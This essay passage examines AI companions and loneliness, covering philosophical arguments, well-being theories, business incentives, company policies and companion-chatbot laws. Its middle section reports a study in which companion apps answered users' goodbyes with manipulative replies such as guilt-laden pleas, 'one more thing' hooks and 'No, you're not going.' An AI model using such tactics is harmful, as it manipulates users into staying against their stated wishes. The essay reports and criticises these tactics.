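The three-week trial with word games found no overall effect on people's relationships, but it was too short to rule out a loss of social skills, which would probably take years in adults. Children may be more at risk because they are still learning these skills. In an essay for The New York Times, Turkle predicted that children who relate too consistently to objects without empathy will lose the ability to feel empathy, a prediction that trials with adults can't test.

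Surveys of users can't easily test the argument either, because people who find human closeness difficult may be more drawn to agents to begin with. Ciriello and colleagues found that among people who avoid closeness, or who waver between wanting it and withdrawing, lonelier people were more intimate with an AI companion. Among people comfortable with closeness, lonelier people were less intimate with one.

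A deeper reply is that a machine could improve human relationships. Danaher observes that two people can't easily be equals when one depends on the other for care. If a robot did some of the caring, a father and son might spend more of each visit as friends. An agent might help in a similar way by listening to worries that someone has already told their sister many times, though the sister may then hear less about her sibling's life.

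Designers could also build agents that demand more. Sparrow and Sparrow think this creates a dilemma. Other people's needs are part of what makes relationships rewarding, so makers program robot pets to sulk when their owners neglect them. But a robot that people can't switch off or ignore loses much of its convenience. An agent that sulked might give its user practice in patience, but the user would be giving up time for a need that isn't real.

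### Loneliness as a signal

Bloom is no enemy of artificial company, having co-written a paper called "In Praise of Empathic A.I." His worry is that it might work too well. He cites the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who described loneliness as a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. Bloom's argument is roughly:

1. Loneliness hurts, and the pain pushes people to repair their relationships.
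2. An agent can take away the pain without repairing anything.
3. People who no longer feel the pain will make fewer repairs.
4. Good relationships are worth more than relief from loneliness.
5. Therefore, relieving loneliness with an agent has a cost, which may be greater than the benefit.

The repairs he has in mind are often small, like texting a friend or turning up for brunch. Loneliness can also make people ask what they are doing wrong. If a man's friends look bored whenever he talks about Italian futurism, he may learn to explain it better or to change the subject. An agent that seems fascinated by everything he says gives him no reason to do either.

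The third premise is the doubtful one. Someone who takes painkillers for a broken ankle still has the bone set, and an hour of relief from loneliness might even make it easier to pick up the phone. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, there was also no sign that the relief lasted until the next day, so the signal presumably came back. Bloom's argument therefore applies better to a future agent that ends loneliness than to the agents researchers have tested. Today's agents could still do harm if they're always there when their users would otherwise have called somebody.

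Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal of loneliness, especially some who are old or cognitively impaired. His examples are people who have outlived all their friends, or whose blindness or immobility keeps them at home. For them, he says, loneliness "just causes needless suffering", and offering comfort is humane. This is a convincing reply to the general argument, because pain that can't lead to any repair no longer serves the purpose that justified it.

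But the exception may cover fewer people than it seems to, because someone else can often provide the company they lack. Sparrow and Sparrow cite Australian figures from the 1990s in which older people living alone spent over 79 per cent of their waking time in isolation. For some, the only regular company is the person who cleans the house. A man who can't walk to a café can still have a visitor if a neighbour knows he is lonely, but the neighbour may never find out if an agent keeps him content.

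Turkle makes a political version of this point to Laine Perfas. She says that societies are cutting money for therapy and social work and then presenting chatbots as the answer to the shortage. Her argument is a good reason to fund social work, but a poor reason to leave someone lonely in the meantime, because their misery is unlikely to change the budget.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and the arguments above are stronger or weaker depending on who is right.

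According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. A hedonist therefore rejects Sparrow's distinction between being happier and being better off, and considers comfort good even if it rests on a mistake. For the hedonist, the mistake matters only if it leads to pain later, for example when the user discovers the truth or the company closes the app.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, and that merely believing they have it isn't enough. Sparrow and Sparrow rely on this idea when they say that people want to be loved, not just to feel loved. But the idea can also support artificial company, since a woman who wants something to talk to while she cooks gets that from an agent. If she wants somebody to miss her when she's away, the agent doesn't give her that, however often it tells her that it does.

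Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Weijers and Munn note that such lists often include friendship. If an agent can't be a friend, its company doesn't provide that good, but neither does reading a novel, which does no harm. Many lists also include pleasure, so an agent's comfort can still have some value. Sparrow takes the harsher view that illusory experiences have none.

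### A week in Lisbon and the rest of a life

Marta, who is recently separated and alone in Lisbon for a week, can use an agent in the evenings. Edith (also invented) is 88 and housebound. Her friends have died, a carer comes on weekday mornings and her daughter visits on Sundays. She could talk to an agent every day for the rest of her life. Both women know that the agent is a machine.

| Theory | Marta's week | Edith's remaining years |
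|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good, if she wouldn't have had a better evening with people | Good, if her visitors keep coming |
| Satisfied desires | Good if she wants conversation, little use if she wants her marriage back | Good if she wants conversation, little use if she wants someone to love her |
| Objective goods | Some comfort, and her friendships are waiting at home | Some comfort, but friendship is still missing |

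For Marta, most of the objections are weak. She isn't looking for a lifelong friend, and seven evenings are unlikely to ruin her social skills. Bloom's argument applies best, because she can act on her loneliness, and she misses out if the agent keeps her from the hotel bar. Even then, she can make up for most of that when she gets home.

Edith's case is harder. She has few chances to use the skills that Turkle worries about, and she can't do much about her loneliness herself. But the reciprocity argument matters more in her case, because the agent might be her main companion for years, and the deception argument will matter more if her memory fails. Someone who holds an objective-list theory can say that her life lacks friendship, but taking the agent away wouldn't provide it.

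The worst outcome for Edith is that her daughter stops visiting because her mother seems content. This would be bad even if only pleasure mattered. Suppose that a daily chat makes her 6 points less lonely for an hour, about the immediate drop in the week-long experiment, and that her daughter's visit makes her 20 points less lonely for three hours (the durations and the 20 points are invented). Over a week, the relief would be:

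seven chats: 7 × 6 × 1 = 42

one visit: 1 × 20 × 3 = 60

Edith would lose more from the missing visit than she gained from the agent. On the other two theories, her loss would probably be even greater, because her daughter loves her. If the visits continue, all three theories support letting her have the agent, as long as she wants it and understands what it is. So in her case, whether her daughter keeps visiting matters more than which theory is true.

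Sparrow and Sparrow would explain to people like Edith what the machines can and can't do, then ask them what they want. They insist that the choice should include realistic alternatives, such as a human carer who comes for less time, rather than just a robot or nothing. They think it very unlikely that older people would choose robots for most caring roles, though they acknowledge that residents in one nursing-home study were enthusiastic about theirs.

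## Whether designers should encourage companionship

Marta and Edith can decide whether they want an agent's company, but designers decide what that company is like. They choose whether the agent remembers last night's conversation, whether it sends the first message, and how it replies when somebody says goodbye. The choices that earn their employers money are not always the best ones for a lonely person.

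### How attachment earns money

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Advertising revenue grows with every minute a person spends on the app. Subscriptions work differently, because a long conversation costs the company computing power and brings in nothing extra. What matters is how long customers keep paying. If the same share of subscribers leaves every month, the average subscriber stays for:

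months = 1 ÷ share leaving each month

In an invented example, an app costs $15 a month and 10 per cent of subscribers leave each month, so the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $150. If attachment to a character cuts the share who leave each month to 5 per cent, the average stay doubles to 20 months and the total paid to $300. The company loses the same revenue whether a subscriber cancels because she has made friends or because she is bored.

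Companies also have reasons not to encourage attachment. Software that seems clingy can put customers off, and several families have sued over deaths. So the incentive to encourage attachment isn't enough to show that apps exploit it.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for such exploitation when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, for example by typing "gtg", which would let a company know that they are about to leave. Users did so in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot. The share passed half in very long conversations.

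The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a message like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.AI, 13.5 per cent for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 per cent. In the abstract, the researchers call these "real farewells", but GPT-4o sent all of them.

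Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it had no advertising or paid extras. Its clean record shows that an app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. The record is weaker evidence that the business model explains the difference, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of the other two. On Character.AI, users invent the characters, so a possessive boyfriend character may reflect one user's taste for drama rather than company policy, though the company could still filter out the character's worst lines.

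To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion was randomly assigned to answer with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

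| Reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
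| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used two tactics. The last experiment used a curter goodbye, "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the other replies look better by comparison.)

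The most effective reply was the promise of one more thing to say. People who got it sent about 16 times as many messages as people who got an ordinary goodbye, though that meant only three or four short messages and an extra 82 seconds. In a replication with 1,160 people, this reply made them more curious but no keener on continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship.

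Anger partly explained why people stayed, since some wrote back to complain, but guilt did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three quarters of these users had repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent had been polite about it, including one who answered a chatbot's plea with "You have been more than enough."

The cruder tactics, pleading and restraint, made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The promise of one more thing had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Customers' reactions may therefore lead companies to drop pleading and restraint but keep the promise, which is the most effective tactic. This is a good argument for a rule against such promises.

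These experiments provide less evidence about harm. Participants left because the study told them to, and an extra minute and a half of chat is harmless. It matters more if an app prolongs the chat every night at bedtime with someone who has used it for a year. Guilt might also work better on that person than on a new user, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Seven design choices

De Freitas proposes keeping the features that make an agent a dependable source of comfort, namely constant availability, validation and empathic replies. He would remove simulated distress, guilt and abrupt updates. This is a useful starting point, but Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of an agreeable model suggests that validation can go too far.

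The case for removal is clearest for agents' claims to have feelings. An agent can recognise that a user is sad without saying that it will be sad when the user goes. Saying it will be sad invites the user to look after it, which De Freitas suspects works best on adolescents and on older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have required companions to announce that they are "unable to feel human emotion". The announcement might inform some users, but it could sound like a rebuff to a man who has just described his wife's death. An agent that makes no false claims about having feelings doesn't need the announcement.

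Memory lets an agent ask how a user's job interview went, which can make the user feel known but also makes the agent harder to replace. In the four-week trial that varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship, memory made no difference to people's social health, so designers have little reason to expect great benefit or harm from it within a month. More likely harms are a leak of private confessions and the loss of a shared history when a company closes. Letting users copy and delete their conversations reduces both risks.

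Voice lets people use an agent while driving or when they can't type easily, and it may strengthen the sense that somebody is there. The trial by MIT and OpenAI found no significant difference between voice and text in loneliness or dependence after four weeks. Voice has particular risks for people with dementia, who may mistake it for a relative's, and for drivers, who may be distracted from the road.

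Unprompted messages from the agent could help someone who is too low to start a conversation, but they also let the company decide when a user thinks about the app. Some of ElliQ's users were surprised or annoyed when the robot spoke first, but the research on ElliQ didn't compare the same robot with and without this feature. A greeting at an hour the user has chosen seems harmless, but an "I miss you" message during dinner with friends draws a lonely person's attention away from the contact they need.

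Lawmakers often favor reminding users that a chatbot is not a person. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Some evidence suggests that the effect would be modest. People in De Freitas's loneliness experiments felt better after talking to a chatbot they knew was artificial, so knowing this doesn't remove the appeal. Most of the regular users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed also had sessions of half an hour or less, so a reminder every three hours would miss most people. The few it reached might be in the worst state. To a woman who has been awake and talking since midnight, "take a break, this is not a person" could feel like another rejection. A gentler reminder would ask whether she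 wants to stop there and continue tomorrow.

Encouraging users to contact people addresses displacement most directly. An agent can help someone word a text to an old friend or rehearse an awkward conversation, and people who rehearsed one with AI were more likely to go through with it. The Echo trial scheduled calls to people participants already knew, which may explain part of its benefit, but no trial seems to have tested an agent's encouragement by itself. Telling someone to call their family is useless if their relatives have died and may be dangerous if they are violent, so an agent should find out who is in a person's life before recommending that they contact anyone.

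The last choice is whether users should have to switch companionship on. Cockram and colleagues suggested something like this for cars. A switch protects people who haven't asked for companionship. But their first choice is a poor guide to what they will want later, since some Character.AI users drifted towards companionship over a year. Users also don't always choose what is good for them, as more than half preferred the most agreeable of three models. And a switch labelled "companion" may embarrass the people it could help. Calling it "chatty" and asking users again after a month would address some of these problems.

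### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has published the most specific figures. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people was:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million

OpenAI distinguished ordinary engagement from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In its own automated tests on difficult conversations of this kind, an updated model gave the replies the company wanted 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before releasing models. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during long sessions. The estimate of 1.2 million depends on how well software can recognise dependence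 from text, and it would miss users who neglect their friends but don't mention it.

Anthropic's approach rests more on principle. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave, says that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. It also tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic hasn't given an estimate like OpenAI's of how many users are dependent, but its 2025 study reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10 per cent of coaching and counselling conversations. Most requests were presumably harmless, but discouraging unhealthy reliance requires some willingness to disagree with users.

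In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. This goes much further than a reminder, but it doesn't help adults who can't stop, and it depends on how well the company can tell who is an adult.

None of the three policies replaces outside evidence. OpenAI wrote and graded its own test, and a company could meet a target for "undesired replies" while its users still saw less of their friends. An independent audit like De Freitas's of how agents respond when users say goodbye, repeated every few months, would be comparatively cheap, and companies would find it harder to make the results look good.

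### The law in late 2026

California, New York and China have rules in force for companion agents, but the rules protect different people. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

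| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | Where a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | All users, with extra pop-ups for those who show signs of dependence |
| Reminder about time | Known minors, every three hours | None | All users, every two hours of continuous use |
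| Signs of suicide risk | Refer the user to crisis services | Detect the signs and refer the user to crisis services | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Extra rules for minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | None | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other such services under 14 |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 200,000 yuan, and an order to stop the service |

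California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, some video game characters, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions. Companies must publish their procedures for responding to users who mention suicide and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but the law doesn't require them to remind adults to take breaks.

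New York's rules, in effect since 5 November 2025 according to the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), define companions more narrowly. They cover only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and also keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that discusses emotions only when the user raises them might fall outside the law, even if its users bond with it just as closely. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could claim this exemption, even though many people find company in such assistants.

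In June 2026 New York's legislature went further for children by passing S 9051, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill would forbid companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. At that point it still awaited the governor's signature.

China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, are the only ones of the three that cover how a conversation ends. When a user asks to leave, by voice, button or keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. A chatbot that replied "I want to say one more thing" would probably break that rule. Providers also may not make it a goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers must give notice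 before closing a service, which might reduce some of the grief that users of Soulmate and Replika described.

China's measures require the two-hourly reminder for anybody who uses a service continuously, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among duties towards users who show signs of dependence. The law firm also notes that the measures don't mention foreign providers and probably don't apply to them. The largest fine is about $30,000, the same as New York's maximum for two days, so the power to shut a service down is the more serious threat.

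The same Chinese measures also encourage companies to expand companionship services for older people, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, a Chinese comparison based on the draft measures, Xin Yanyan (2026) argues that American law lets users decide what form an artificial relationship takes and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. This contrast describes the rules for adults fairly well, but New York's bill on minors doesn't fit it.

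The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Congress has also focused mostly on children. The House passed an online safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but it lacks the duty of care, a general obligation to protect young users, that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Other bills address companionship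 directly. The SAFE KIDS Act responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*), and another bill would forbid romantic interactions with children (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*). None of these appears to have become law.

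Meanwhile, states are still working on chatbot laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 bills in 37 states this year. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that companies are helping to shape these bills and want wording that exempts some of their main products. The wording of definitions like New York's can matter more than the size of a fine.

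### Encourage, permit or discourage

The case for encouraging companionship starts from the relief people feel after talking to a caring chatbot. Some of them have nobody else to talk to at the time, and a designer who makes the agent cold takes that relief away without giving them a friend. This argument is convincing for Edith, but less so as a policy for a product with millions of users, because a feature that encourages companionship reaches all of them, and most have somebody they could call.

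Those who would permit companionship point out that adults know they are talking to a machine and can judge for themselves whether they like it. The average effects found so far, good and bad, are too small to justify either promoting companionship or forbidding it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, takes a similar position even on children. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls to age verification and blanket bans. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) objects to one of the federal bills on civil-liberties grounds. A weakness of merely permitting companionship is that companies that keep whichever version of an agent retains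 the most customers can end up encouraging attachment without anyone having decided to.

The argument for discouraging companionship is that warmer models produced more attachment over a month and no clear improvement in social health. On this view, companies should have to show a lasting benefit before they sell companionship. But making agents colder might send the loneliest users to less careful apps, and nobody has shown that discouraging companionship makes people less lonely.

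These positions differ mainly on what a person would do without the agent, how long they will use it, and what the company gains if they keep using it. The answers vary by product.

An agent built into a car can keep people company when they drive alone. The alternative is often the radio, and the conversation normally ends when the trip does. A carmaker has already sold the car, so it gains less from attachment than the maker of a companion app would, unless it charges a subscription for the agent. It seems right to allow companionship here, through a chatty mode that the driver switches on and that goes silent when the road gets difficult. The agent should offer to call a friend where the law lets drivers talk on the phone, and it should never try to keep a tired driver talking instead of stopping. If it remembers earlier trips, asks unprompted how the driver feels and discusses personal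 matters, New York's law probably applies. The agent would then have to say that it isn't human when a ten-hour drive starts, and again after three, six and nine hours. The later reminders would also be good times to suggest a rest.

A travel app is also used for short periods, and unlike most companion bots, it can help a lonely person meet other people. Marta's app could mention that the hotel has a shared table at eight, or find her a walking tour. Designers should encourage this kind of company. They should be more careful about having the app itself act as a companion, because it may earn a commission on what it recommends. A traveller who has just told it about her divorce is unlikely to notice that the comforting dinner cruise it suggests also pays the highest commission. Keeping paid recommendations out of personal conversations would mostly solve this problem. Making the app friendlier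 may also change its legal position, because California and New York exempt bots that do only customer service, and a bot that asks Marta whether she is lonely tonight is doing more than that.

The case for discouraging companionship is stronger when an app is aimed at teenagers. They are still learning to get along with people, they may use the app for years, and a company funded by subscriptions or advertising earns more the longer they keep using it. Almost all the trials of chatbots and loneliness tested adults, so nobody knows how large the harm to teenagers is, or whether there is any. That uncertainty is a reason to leave out virtual partners, chatbots' claims to be distressed, unprompted messages, and attempts to keep users talking when they say goodbye, since teenagers don't need any of these.

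This is a weaker reason for a complete ban like New York's. A shy 15-year-old might use a character to practise asking someone to a dance, and if he can't use companion apps, he can turn to a general-purpose assistant, which the ban may not cover. Enforcing a ban also means checking everybody's age. A limited tool for practising conversations, which ends each session by asking who he might try the conversation with, would keep much of the benefit. But it would probably make less money than a virtual girlfriend, so companies are unlikely to choose it unless the law prohibits the alternative.
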